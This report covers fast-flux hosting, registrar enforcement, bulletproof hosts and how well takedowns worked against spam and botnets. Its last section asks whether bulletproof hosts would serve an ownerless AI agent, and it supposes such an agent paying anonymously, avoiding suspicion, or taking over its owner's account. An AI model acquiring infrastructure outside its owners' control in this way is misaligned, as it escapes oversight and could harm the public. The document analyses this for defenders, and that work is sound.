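Holz, Gorecki and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks*, looked up a domain from a spam email of July 2007. They got five addresses on home connections in the United States, Germany and Portugal. Ten minutes later the same lookup returned five completely different ones. The following timeline is invented, but the website's addresses change as they did in that case:

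| Time | What the defender does | Result with single flux | Result with double flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Looks up the website and its name servers | Five home connections; name servers at one hosting company | Five home connections; name servers on other home connections |
| 10:10 | Repeats the lookups | Five new website addresses; same name servers | Five new website addresses; new name server addresses |
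| 11:00 | Has repeated the lookups every ten minutes | Up to 35 website addresses | Up to 35 website addresses, plus those of the name servers |
| 15:00 | Gets one home computer disconnected | Website still loads | Website still loads |
| Next day | Asks the name servers' host to act | Website disappears until the criminals set up new name servers | No single host to ask |

One domain that Holz and colleagues monitored went through more than 600 addresses in 12.5 hours, or about 50 an hour. Nobody can write complaints that fast, and each complaint would be about a machine whose owner is probably also a victim.

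Fast flux makes sites less reliable, because name servers fail and people switch off their home computers, but phishers can tolerate the failures. Over seven weeks, about 4.4 percent of lookups of fast-flux domains failed, compared with 0.01 percent for a group of popular legitimate sites.

### Detecting it

Legitimate websites that use content delivery networks also change addresses quickly. Holz and colleagues separated the two by looking at where the addresses were. A content delivery network chooses its data centres, while a criminal has to take infected computers wherever they happen to be. Their detector looks up a domain twice, waiting for the first answer to expire, and calculates

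$$f = 1.32\,n_A + 18.54\,n_{ASN},$$

where $n_A$ is the number of different addresses and $n_{ASN}$ is the number of autonomous systems they belong to. A score above 142.38 indicates fast flux. Ten addresses in a single network score 31.7, and ten addresses across eight networks score 161.5.

These weights come from data on 128 fast-flux domains and 5,803 legitimate ones. The detector classified 99.98 percent of the domains correctly in cross-validation, which amounts to only about one mistake. The percentage is less impressive than it looks, because labeling every domain legitimate would have been 97.8 percent accurate.

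They then applied it to 7,389 domains from spam sent in August 2007 and classified 29.7 percent as fast flux. Many of these were variants of the same name, and the criminals had registered only 563 separate names.

The score would work less well against relays on rented servers, such as some of Funnull's. Twenty addresses split between Amazon and Microsoft would score only about 63 if each company's addresses were in a single autonomous system. In 2025 the NSA still considered it hard to tell malicious fast flux from legitimate services quickly and reliably, and advised defenders to exempt known content delivery networks from blocking.

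### How much longer the sites lasted

Moore and Clayton's *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007) tested reported phishing sites twice an hour for eight weeks in early 2007. It treated the Rock Phish gang separately because the gang ran its sites through pools of relays and had just begun to use fast flux.

| Type of site | Number | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
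| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock Phish domains without fast flux | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |

The second and third rows are the fairer comparison, since Moore and Clayton believed the same gang ran both. The fast-flux domains lasted roughly twice as long. But 57 domains is a small sample, and some registrars may have been slow to act because they hadn't seen the technique before.

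The longer lifetime matters because victims keep arriving. Moore and Clayton estimated that an ordinary site caught 18 people on its first day and eight more on each further day. At that rate, a site would catch about 75 people in 196 hours, compared with 30 in 62 hours. They had no visitor figures for fast-flux sites. Those sites may have drawn more people, because *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* found that fast-flux attacks accounted for 68 percent of phishing spam.

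The Rock Phish data also show why removing relays achieved so little. When the gang lost machines, it usually added new ones the same day (a correlation of 0.74). It replaced domains less systematically (0.34), probably because buying them took money and manual work. Machine and domain removals were almost uncorrelated from day to day, so internet providers and registrars were apparently not coordinating.

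Criminals still use fast flux. The NSA cites the Hive and Nefilim ransomware attacks and the Russian hacking group Gamaredon as examples, but gives no figures for how common the technique is. Some bulletproof hosts sell it as an extra. One advertised that Spamhaus would blocklist only the relays, not its customers' own servers.

### Suspending, sinkholing and tracing

Fast flux still needs a domain name, a registrar that leaves the name active, and a hidden server.

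A registrar can suspend the name without first finding any of the machines, which makes every relay useless to visitors who rely on that name. The site may remain reachable for most of a day through internet providers that have stored the old DNS answer, as Moore and Clayton observed. The criminal can also buy another name, and malware may contain fallback names, as the Srizbi botnet's did.

Sinkholing redirects a domain name to a server that defenders control. Infected computers that try to reach their command server then connect to the defenders' server instead, so defenders can record the computers' addresses and tell internet providers which customers need help. A company or internet provider can redirect the name for its own users by changing the answers its domain lookup service gives. To redirect it for everyone, defenders need the registrar or registry to change the domain's records,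 and perhaps a court order. Sinkholing doesn't remove the infection, though, and computers that know another working domain name can reconnect to the criminals.

Finding the hidden server is harder. Holz and colleagues proposed that an internet provider with a relay on its network send requests to the website through that relay and watch where the relay forwards them. This would reveal the address of the hidden server, or possibly of another relay. Police could seize the server and its data, which suspending a name can't achieve. But a fast-flux network may have several hidden servers. When the researchers probed 300 relays, the replies they passed back came in three different configurations, which suggested at least three hidden servers. If police seize only one and leave the name active, the criminals can direct the relays to a backup.

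It therefore makes sense to trace the server first and to suspend or sinkhole the domain name when police seize the server. But waiting exposes more victims, which is hard to justify for a phishing site if police have no realistic prospect of reaching the server.

### EstDomains

All of this assumes the registrar cooperates. If it refuses, complainants can turn to the domain registry or to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. ICANN accredits registrars to sell names under generic endings such as .com, but has no such control over most country endings.

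In 2008 ICANN terminated its contract with EstDomains, the registrar for sites that RBNExploit linked to RBN. Cybercriminals had long favoured the company, according to Virus Bulletin (2008), but ICANN (2008) based the termination on the criminal convictions of EstDomains' president, Vladimir Tsastsin. An Estonian court had found him guilty of credit card fraud, money laundering and document forgery. The contract let ICANN drop a registrar whose officers had such convictions, so ICANN didn't have to prove anything about the customers.

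ICANN gave EstDomains notice of termination on 28 October. EstDomains objected the next day, and ICANN put the termination on hold while it investigated. ICANN's *Notice of Termination* (2008) lifted the hold on 7 November, and the accreditation ended on 24 November. Any criminal customer who followed the news had almost four weeks to prepare.

According to ICANN's *281,000 Domains to be Transferred from EstDomains to Directi* (2008), the domain names registered through EstDomains moved to Directi, a registrar that EstDomains had chosen and ICANN had approved. Customers kept their names at no extra cost. A phishing site would also have kept its name unless Directi suspended it.

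ICANN had good reason to transfer the 281,000 names rather than delete them, because deleting them all would have broken the websites and email of every honest customer. The termination stopped EstDomains from selling more names, but it left Directi to remove the malicious ones already registered.

### What registrars have to do now

ICANN began enforcing stricter contract terms on 5 April 2024. A registrar must now promptly investigate reports of abuse. Once it has actionable evidence that a domain name is being used for what ICANN calls DNS abuse, it must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt that use. The term covers phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and some spam, but not copyright infringement or some kinds of fraud.

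Trustname, an Estonian company that called itself "bulletproof", was the first registrar to lose its accreditation under these terms, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports that Trustname said on its website that it required court orders from the United States, Estonia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis before it would act against a name. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) describes a case in which Trustname confirmed that a customer had registered a name to distribute malware, then warned the customer of a possible suspension within three business days and advised being "fully ready for domain migration".

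Trustname promised improvements in February 2026, but the share of its domain names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7 percent in January to 10 percent in August, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*. ICANN sent four breach notices in 78 days and ended Trustname's accreditation on 11 September. As with EstDomains, the existing names go to another registrar.

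The case shows that ICANN can now remove a registrar for ignoring abuse without waiting for a criminal conviction. The direct effect is small. Trustname had fewer than 1,500 domain names under generic endings, so 10 percent of them is fewer than 150.

By comparison, the consulting firm Interisle (2026) found that 8.5 million of the 85 million generic domain names created in 2025 were on blocklists by May 2026. Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted names, and at one registrar 88 percent of new names were blocklisted. Registrars and registries had suspended only a small percentage of the blocklisted names.

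Interisle thinks the true number of malicious names may be closer to 16.8 million, or 20 percent. To get this estimate, it takes the 10.1 million listed names it expects by the end of 2026 and adds two unlisted names for every three listed ones, the ratio an ICANN study found among names registered in batches. The 10 percent figure is much firmer, though it includes scam sites that may fall outside ICANN's definition of abuse.

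ICANN opened 463 investigations under the new terms between April 2024 and December 2025 and issued four formal breach notices (ICANN, 2026). Many registrars comply before that stage, so the low number of notices doesn't prove weak enforcement. But ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) lists eleven registrars that received termination notices in April 2026 alone, mainly over unpaid fees, which are much easier to prove than a slow response to abuse.

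Criminals buy domain names in bulk, but registrars' current duty also applies to only one reported name at a time. GNSO (2026), a report from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain names, discusses requiring registrars to check for related names when they find a malicious one. ICANN's researchers found related names for 56.4 percent of the malicious registrations they studied, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*. They used public data, so a registrar that can also see its customers' accounts and payments might find more.

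Even a diligent registrar can do little about a phishing page on a shared platform, because suspending the platform's domain name would also take all its other users offline. The platform has to remove the page instead. CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* reports that nearly a third of 29,300 phishing indicators involved hosting platforms.

ICANN is also considering rules that would make bulk registration harder for customers without an established record. Murphy (2026), in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs*, points out that these could obstruct AI agents that register domain names. The rules would affect an ownerless agent only if it wanted a website or another service that people could find by name. An agent that only makes outgoing connections, for example to buy inference or do freelance work on somebody else's platform,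 needs no domain name, so a registrar would have nothing to suspend.

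## Measuring how quickly customers came back

Whether a shutdown works depends on what the host's customers do next. Some move to another host, some give up, and other criminals may take over the business they leave behind. A count of spam or live servers before and after the shutdown shows only the net result.

### How to judge a shutdown

An investigator can measure a takedown's effect by counting spam, live command servers or victims. Spam is easy to count, and its volume falls within hours when a botnet loses its command servers, but most spam never reaches an inbox. Live command servers are closer to what a takedown removes, but a server may control a hundred infected computers or a hundred thousand. Victims matter most but are the hardest to count, because many never report their losses.

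The investigator then compares the outcome with a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the shutdown. The figure from the day before the shutdown is a poor baseline because online crime follows trends and seasonal patterns regardless of shutdowns.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied booters, websites that flood a target with traffic for a few dollars. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest. In the records of the security company Netscout, weekly attacks of the kind most booters sell then fell from roughly 100,000 to 70,000, or 30 percent. Vu and colleagues fitted a model with terms for the long-term trend, the month, the seizures and Christmas 2021, when there was no such takedown. The coefficient for the seizures was −0.172, which multiplies the expected number of attacks by $e^{-0.172}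 \approx 0.84$, a fall of 16 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore gives nearly twice the effect that the model does. The term for Christmas 2021 corresponds to a fall of 18 percent.

To tell displaced customers from newcomers, the investigator has to track individual customers. Before the shutdown, the investigator lists whatever each one would probably take to a new host, such as domain names, encryption certificates, cryptocurrency wallets, or the keys malware uses to recognise its command server, and afterwards searches other networks for the same items. A customer whose items turn up elsewhere has moved. A criminal with none of the listed items is probably new, but may be an old customer who started afresh.

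The investigator also needs a comparison group of sites at a similar host that stayed online, because criminal websites often disappear even without a shutdown. If 40 percent of sites vanish within a month at the host that was shut down and 30 percent vanish at the other, the shutdown explains only about 10 percentage points of the loss.

Vu and colleagues followed the booters through the new domain names their operators announced on Telegram. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The new sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the seized ones had, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two biggest booters, which escaped the seizures, grew no faster than before, so the recovery apparently came from new and smaller ones. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time, all 11 came back and the number of attacks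 barely changed.

### How far spam fell after McColo

McColo's disconnection on 11 November 2008 is the best-measured shutdown of a bulletproof host. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) analysed mail from 6 October to 24 November at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail held steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. Spam fell sharply after the shutdown and varied much less from day to day, which suggests that a few very large senders had stopped.

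The spam that disappeared was disproportionately easy to block. The provider rejected mail to nonexistent addresses for some of its customers, turning away as many as 900,000 messages in a day before the shutdown and only about 50,000 afterwards. Mail from blocklisted addresses also fell by more than spam as a whole. Simple checks would have stopped much of the missing spam anyway, so the spam reaching people's inboxes probably fell by less than the total. Clayton's data end 13 days after the shutdown, too early to tell how long the effect lasted.

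ITPro's *Worldwide spam spewing server taken down* gives 35 to 50 percent as security companies' common estimate of the fall in spam, and 80 percent as the estimate of one company, Marshal. Google's review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009), puts the fall at 70 percent. But in a mailing-list exchange continued by Kelly's *McColo and SPAM* (2008), one network operator who received over two million messages a day reported "exactly no decrease".

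Several differences could explain the spread:

- Marshal compared spam with its level at the beginning of November, not on the day before the shutdown. A week later the merged company Marshal8e6 put the fall at 70 percent, according to Hines (2008), in *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*.
- The 35 to 50 percent figure refers to attempts to send mail. A company that counts only what gets past its blocklists would measure a different fall, as the British data show.
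- Botnets don't send equally to everyone. In spring 2008 the Srizbi botnet, whose command servers were at McColo, sent about 15 percent of the spam at the University of Wisconsin and around 40 percent at a company in Tokyo.

Estimates of when spam recovered also differed. *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (Hines, 2009) reports that Symantec was already measuring spam at pre-takedown volumes in early February 2009. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), using a seven-day average, dates the return to the second half of March. In January, Google had reported a 156 percent rise since November. If that rise was from the low point, spam was then at about 77 percent of its pre-takedown level. Computerworld's *Spam recovers from knockout blow* reports that Richard Cox of Spamhaus agreed with Google that spam was back.

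"Back" here means that spam had returned to its November 2008 level. Google's figures show spam growing by about 0.3 percent a day in the third quarter of 2008. If that growth would otherwise have continued, spam in late March 2009 was still roughly 30 percent below the level it would have reached. But Google also described the volume before the shutdown as fairly constant, and in that case the recovery was complete.

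### One botnet before and after

Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, tracked spam from the Srizbi botnet separately from other spam. Srizbi used its own network software, with connection settings that no ordinary operating system had, so they could recognise an infected machine from the first packet it sent. They collected data at the University of Wisconsin, the Tokyo company, a research network, and a link between Japan and the United States. The data run from July 2007 to April 2009, but only the research network and the link were recording on the day of the shutdown.

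The Tokyo company's data have a gap from August to December 2008, but they allow a comparison of the months on either side. Subtracting Srizbi's messages from the total gives these figures, in millions of spam messages a month:

| Period | Srizbi | Other spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2008, average | 8.8 | 13.2 | 22.0 |
| January 2009 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| February 2009 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
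| March 2009 | 0.2 | 13.3 | 13.5 |

By March, the company was receiving as much spam from other sources as it had earlier, but nothing had replaced the spam from Srizbi. Mori and colleagues suspect that spammers moved from Srizbi to other botnets. If so, those botnets were not yet sending the company as much extra spam as Srizbi had sent. At the research network, by contrast, spam had almost returned to its old volume by April.

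The old version of Srizbi disappeared from the Pacific link on the day of the shutdown and never returned. A newer version, first seen in late October, also stopped but came back about two weeks later on fewer machines. The shutdown doesn't fully explain the low numbers after that, because in February 2009 Microsoft added Srizbi to the malware-removal tool it distributes to Windows users.

### How Srizbi's owners got it back

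A machine infected with Srizbi that could not reach McColo calculated a list of fallback domain names and tried each one. The list changed every three days. FireEye worked out the formula and registered the names before the criminals could. *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) reports that FireEye stopped after registering a couple of hundred because it could not afford to continue.

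The criminals then registered the five names for the next cycle and pointed them to new servers, mostly in Estonia. Late on 25 November, infected machines began to reconnect. According to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008), some 100,000 of them could reach the Estonian servers for about 13 hours before those servers went offline, and one server in Frankfurt was still running. The criminals had time to install a new version of the malware and send a batch of Russian spam.

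At perhaps $10 a name, FireEye would have spent about $2,000 to hold off a botnet that, according to The Register, sent 40 percent of the world's spam. FireEye's Fengmin Gong said holding the names was only meant to allow time to clean the infected machines. When the company gave up, it was still discussing with Microsoft, VeriSign and others how to pay for such work. Anyone planning to disconnect a host should decide beforehand who will hold the fallback names and for how long.

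### Atrivo, 3FN, Real Host and Troyak

Within a day of Atrivo's disconnection in September 2008, another network was announcing 2,560 of Atrivo's IP addresses, so some servers may have been unreachable for only hours.

The court order against 3FN in June 2009 cut spam by 30 percent in Google's data. About a month later, Google's Adam Swidler said spam was roughly halfway back, up 14 percent since the drop, according to SC Magazine's *Spam increased in Q2 despite 3FN takedown*. Those figures are consistent only if he meant 14 percentage points of the original volume, since a 14 percent rise from the low point would have recovered just a third of the drop. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) later reported a full recovery in less than a month. Swidler's estimate is more reliable because he gave it at the time.

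Upstream providers disconnected Real Host, a Latvian host, on 1 August 2009. Spam again fell by 30 percent, but Google's *Q3'09 Spam & Virus Trends from Postini* (2009) found that the effect lasted only two days.

Dark Reading's *Google Sees Spam Surging* quoted Google's Amanda Kleha calling the 3FN shutdown "an open invitation for opportunistic spammers". Newcomers may have driven the recovery, as she suggested, but Google's totals are message counts and don't separate spam sent by newcomers from spam sent by 3FN's old customers.

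Troyak's disconnection on Tuesday 9 March 2010 cut the number of live Zeus command servers from 249 to 181. The count then fell to 149, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Provider takedown guts Zeus infrastructure*, but eWEEK reported that it was back up to 191 by Friday. The count had therefore recovered about two-fifths of its loss within the week. Much of the recovery probably came from the same customers returning, because about 30 of the servers had reconnected through Troyak's new carrier.

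Even the initial fall may overstate the damage. The Associated Press's *Huge botnet amputated, criminals reconnect* (2010) reports that traffic to the servers had spiked the weekend before the fall, perhaps because the criminals knew what was coming and were redirecting infected computers to new servers.

Arrests reduced Zeus more than Troyak's disconnection did. After police began making arrests on 29 September 2010, the number of active Zeus control domains fell from more than 90 to 20 in four days, Krebs on Security reported. Removing a botnet's entire control system could also have a bigger effect than disconnecting Troyak did. In March 2011, all 26 command networks that one researcher monitored for the Rustock botnet stopped responding, and an anti-spam activist saw Rustock's output fall from at least 1,000 messages a second to one or two (Krebs on Security, 2011). These figures cover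 only the first days after each event.

### What a temporary fall is worth

A fall that doesn't last still prevents some spam. Suppose a shutdown cuts spam by two-thirds and the volume then recovers evenly over 120 days. The average shortfall is one-third, so the spam prevented is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times 120 = 40 \text{ days' worth.}$$

The same method gives rough values for the real cases:

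| Shutdown | Initial fall | Time to recover | Days' worth of spam prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | 70% | About 130 days | 42 |
| 3FN | 30% | 4 to 8 weeks | 4 to 8 |
| Real Host | 30% | 2 days | 0.3 |

The McColo figure includes Google's January reading, which shows a recovery slightly faster than a steady pace. The upper figure for 3FN assumes that the second half of the recovery took as long as the first.

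Mori and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 billion spam messages a day worldwide. If Google's customers were typical, McColo's shutdown prevented more than 4 trillion messages. That is a large effect from two carriers dropping one customer, even if filters would have caught nearly all of the messages. The figure is too high, however, if criminals later sent extra spam to catch up. In one of the booter datasets, attacks rose above their earlier level after the six weeks, which may have offset part of the reduction.

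### Measurements since 2025

Recent studies mostly follow addresses and domain names. In the two best-documented sanctions cases, address blocks moved at these speeds:

| Blocks | Listing | Movement observed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark's Russian blocks | EU, 20 May 2025 | Mostly 13 April | 37 days before |
| Stark's blocks that went to WorkTitans | EU, 20 May 2025 | From 29 May | 9 days after |
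| Aeza's blocks | US, 1 July 2025 | From 20 July | 19 days after |

Aeza's IP address blocks went to Hypercore, whose AS number had existed only since 10 July. Silent Push soon counted more than 2,100 addresses on the new network and considered this growth unusually fast.

These delays show how quickly the hosts reorganised, not how long customers were offline. A server keeps its IP address when its address block moves to another network, so a customer may notice nothing. Sanctions don't disconnect anyone, so many of these customers never had an outage. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found Media Land's network active despite American sanctions. *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, October 2026) reported that investigators had found Aeza's infrastructure under new names.

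Intel 471 came closer to measuring displacement after yalishanda disappeared in April 2026. It took 2,240 customer domains that had been active before the disappearance and checked them again in June:

| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active on yalishanda's known infrastructure | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

More than half of the domains had not moved. Intel 471 thinks somebody else may have been running the service, or it may have kept working without an operator. It also thinks some of the domains that moved may have gone to yalishanda servers it didn't know about.

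Intel 471 had no comparison group, so the 801 inactive domains can't be used to measure success. Phishing domains rarely last long, and if a third of them would have become inactive within two months anyway, yalishanda's disappearance explains almost none of the loss. The count also misses customers who bought a new domain name at another host, since their old domains would be counted as inactive and they would look like new customers at the other host.

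Payment records could help distinguish returning customers from new ones. US authorities seized the website domain of the host Virtualine in October 2026. Virtualine had received almost one-fifth of the illicit payments to bulletproof hosts that researchers tracked that year, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). If wallets that used to pay Virtualine start paying another host, the customers have moved. If those wallets stop paying and other hosts receive more from unfamiliar wallets, newcomers may have replaced the old customers, or the old customers may have changed wallets.

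### Futile, or worth the time gained

Takedowns look futile if the aim is a lasting fall in total crime. Spam returned to its old level within months of McColo's shutdown and within two days of Real Host's. Booter attacks recovered in six weeks, and the second round of seizures had no clear effect. Google concluded in 2010 that disconnecting hosts was bringing diminishing returns and that taking down individual botnets had not changed spam levels much. It cited a 6 percent rise in spam between early 2009 and early 2010. But spam in early 2009 was still recovering from McColo's shutdown, so that comparison makes 2010 look worse than it was.

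The case for takedowns rests on what happened to particular criminals. The old version of Srizbi never came back, nearly half of the first 48 booters closed for good, and most visitors to the rest didn't follow them to new domain names. The total amount of crime can still recover fully, because other criminals take their place, but these losses matter to an investigator who is targeting one group rather than the whole trade.

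Spammers took longer to recover from McColo's shutdown than from the later ones because several of the largest botnets depended on that one host. Kleha thought that they then sent less spam, either because they had built sturdier botnets with lower output or because they were trying not to expose their new hosts. Either change would have made the next takedown less effective, which fits the quick recoveries after 3FN and Real Host.

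There is much less data on criminals' costs than on spam. If takedowns made protected hosting scarcer, its price should rise. When yalishanda's former reseller launched a replacement service in 2026, he or she promised better uptime at the same price as earlier offers. One advertisement doesn't establish a market price, but it gives no sign that losing one of the trade's oldest suppliers had made hosting more expensive.

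## Would a bulletproof host knowingly serve an AI agent with no owner?

A bulletproof host may never learn that a customer is an AI agent with no owner, and would then treat it like any other customer who pays in cryptocurrency. If the host does find out, it may serve the agent anyway as long as it pays, refuse it, or exploit it. Nobody has publicly documented a bulletproof host renting a server to an ownerless agent or advertising to one, so any answer is an inference from how these hosts treat people.

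### What a host knows about its customers

Hosts ask new customers for very little. One of the newer services that Intel 471 examined in August 2026 takes orders for virtual servers and domain names through a Telegram bot. Another gives customers a web panel for managing their sites. In April its support staff still registered domain names by hand, but the operator planned to let customers' own software do it.

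A host learns no more about a customer from the payment. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host whose website the FBI seized in October 2026, had a payment option called "BTC [NO-AML]", after the anti-money-laundering checks that it let customers avoid. According to Markovic (2026), in *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals*, customers paid straight into Bitcoin addresses outside any exchange, so they didn't have to worry that somebody would flag the money. A bulletproof host also has good reason not to ask for a passport, because police could seize its customer files and use them as evidence. Even the two legitimate companies that Alrwais and colleagues approached under an invented identity supplied working servers within days.

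An agent that can write chat messages and send bitcoin could therefore become a customer. Hosts mainly worry that a stranger works for the police or a security firm, and an agent that pays on time and asks no odd questions gives them little reason for suspicion.

Hosts that accept only referred customers would be harder for an agent to approach, because an existing customer would have to vouch for it. A long-established host known as ccweb seems to have gone private in mid-2025, and Intel 471 expects other established hosts to follow. The customer who vouched for the agent might not know what it was either, but investigators would have one more person to question.

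A host that realises it is chatting with software still would not know whether the software has an owner. People already use programs to order and manage servers, so the host would naturally assume that somebody is using this one. If an agent's owner died last month, its messages and payments may look exactly as they would if the owner were on holiday. If the agent took over its owner's account, the host would not even see a new customer. An order for expensive processors might attract more attention than anything the agent wrote.

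An agent with money might also not need a bulletproof host, at least until ordinary hosts had thrown it out. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service when requesting it, without opening an account. Any seller of computing power can adopt x402, and a seller that does may know even less about its customers than a criminal host does.

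### Virtualine's rules and what it did about them

If the host does know, its published rules might matter, and Virtualine is the best recent test of whether such rules do. In September 2024 it told a user of the criminal forum Exploit that customers could use its servers for "all illegal/black hat activities", including phishing and card fraud, except "child contents and terrorism activities". CyberBunker had made the same two exceptions. In June 2025, Virtualine boasted on another forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists".

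Virtualine did not enforce the ban on child abuse material, according to the US Department of Justice. Around December 2025 it assigned an IP address to a forum whose users sold sexual images of minors and adults. The forum also promoted hackers who would break into a victim's accounts to steal such images. Starting in January, Virtualine received complaints from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and from a victim's lawyer. It kept the forum online and helped the forum's operators build a second site, where their customers could upload and download the images. Virtualine was still hosting that site when the department announced the seizure on 27 October 2026.

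These are prosecutors' allegations, untested at trial. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reported that the department named no operators and announced no charges. But with that many separate complaints, Virtualine can hardly have been unaware of the forum, and helping to build a second site goes well beyond leaving complaints unread. MaxiDed's owners likewise ran DepFile, a hub for the same kind of material.

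Some hosts may enforce such a ban. A host that quietly removed these customers would leave nothing for prosecutors to describe, so the known cases are probably worse than average. But hosts have more reason to enforce this ban than almost any other rule, because police forces that otherwise seldom cooperate work together against child abuse material. If Virtualine ignored the ban for a paying customer, it would hardly have enforced a rule against AI agents. The advertisements that prosecutors have quoted contain no such rule.

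Criminals do enforce rules that protect them from one another. When yalishanda's service had been down for several days in April 2026, a customer complained on the forum Exploit, which later banned yalishanda for failing to provide what customers had paid for.

Virtualine tried to sell protection to customers who had attracted police interest. In March 2026 it advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers about whom it had received an official request. It would move their servers to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch them back on. Customers also learned from the offer that the police were asking about them, which may have been as useful to them as the move.

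It is unclear whether Virtualine ever carried out such a move. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan* points out that the advertisement proves only that Virtualine promised it. A customer's website may return at another host because the customer had a backup and bought a new server, without Virtualine's help. An investigator would need evidence that Virtualine arranged the move before crediting the plan for the website's return.

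### The seizure of virtualine.net

With a court's permission, the FBI seized virtualine.net, the domain name of Virtualine's sales page, and visitors now see a seizure notice. The seizure need not affect customers' servers, which have their own IP addresses, or their websites, which have their own domain names. A computer infected with a customer's malware contacts that customer's command server and does not need to look up virtualine.net.

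The customer loses the order page, and perhaps the control panel and support mailbox if they used the same domain name. This can matter later, for instance if the customer can't find where to renew an expiring lease. The blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, which Kapko quotes, said the seizure disrupted how customers found the service but did not establish that the operator had stopped working or that customers had lost their servers.

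Dutch police seized about 50 servers from a data centre in Limburg on the day of the announcement. The servers, which belonged to a bulletproof host the police did not name, contained data on more than 3,000 customers. The seizure was almost certainly connected with Virtualine, although Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*, reported that nobody had yet confirmed this. Blik op nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster* reports that the Midden-Nederland police carried out the seizure and that the FBI and German police acted at the same time. Markovic lists the Midden-Nederland police among the FBI's partners against Virtualine.

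The host had advertised complete anonymity but still held records on thousands of people. An agent that relied on a similar promise would probably appear in its host's records too, if only as a wallet address and a list of servers.

Two weeks later, German investigators traced the servers of StealC, a program that steals passwords, to Virtualine. In June the authorities and Microsoft had announced the removal of hundreds of servers and domain names linked to StealC and other malware, but StealC's operators had since rebuilt their network. This time police took more than 100 servers offline, according to Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. Some of Virtualine's customers therefore seem to have kept operating after the domain and the Limburg servers were gone. The authorities announced no arrests and haven't said whether the seized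 customer data led them to StealC.

### The ransomware bans of May 2021

Criminal businesses sometimes turn away a profitable type of customer. On 7 May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. Within about a week XSS and Exploit, the leading Russian-language crime forums, banned ransomware groups from advertising or recruiting partners there. XSS's administrator complained that ransomware had attracted too much publicity.

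The forums seem to have imposed the bans because they feared what the American government might do next. No police force is known to have demanded them. The bans are therefore the nearest precedent for a host dropping an AI agent to avoid a state's attention.

The bans mostly changed the wording of the advertisements. Ransomware groups recruited in private or advertised for "pentesters", the usual term for people who break into a company's systems with its permission. Hackers kept selling access to companies' networks, the main thing ransomware groups buy. In July 2021 a new forum called RAMP opened and welcomed ransomware groups. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that victims paid more than $1 billion in ransoms in 2023, a record at the time.

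French authorities also began investigating XSS in 2021, and Ukrainian police arrested its suspected administrator in Kyiv in July 2025. Exploit still accepted hosts' advertisements in 2024, when Virtualine answered its user there. According to TRM Labs, those who paid Virtualine in 2026 included the ransomware groups Qilin, INC and DragonForce.

Forums and hosts could plausibly make a similar announcement about AI agents after a disaster that the public blamed on one. They would probably be sincere, at least in wanting to stay out of the news. But the forums could enforce their ransomware ban by deleting posts that mentioned it. A host would have to work out which of its customers had no owner, and its customers expect it not to look into who they are.

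### What the host stands to gain and lose

An ownerless agent with one or two servers would be a small customer, and Virtualine's income depended on a few large ones. TRM Labs found that, of the direct payments it could trace to Virtualine in 2026, nearly 44 percent came from a Russian drug marketplace, nearly 17 percent from a sextortion scheme (blackmail with intimate images), and almost 5 percent from ransomware groups. A host might well take risks for its largest customer that it wouldn't take for an agent.

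Here is a rough calculation with invented figures. A host makes a profit of $50 a month on a server, and an agent rents it for a year, which brings in $600. The whole business earns $100,000 a year and would otherwise last another five years, so the host has $500,000 to lose. Serving the agent is worthwhile only if it adds less than

$$\frac{600}{500{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

to the probability that the host loses everything, or about one chance in 830. An agent that intelligence services were hunting would surely exceed that. A host with hardly any profit, such as MaxiDed, would have much less to lose and could accept a larger risk.

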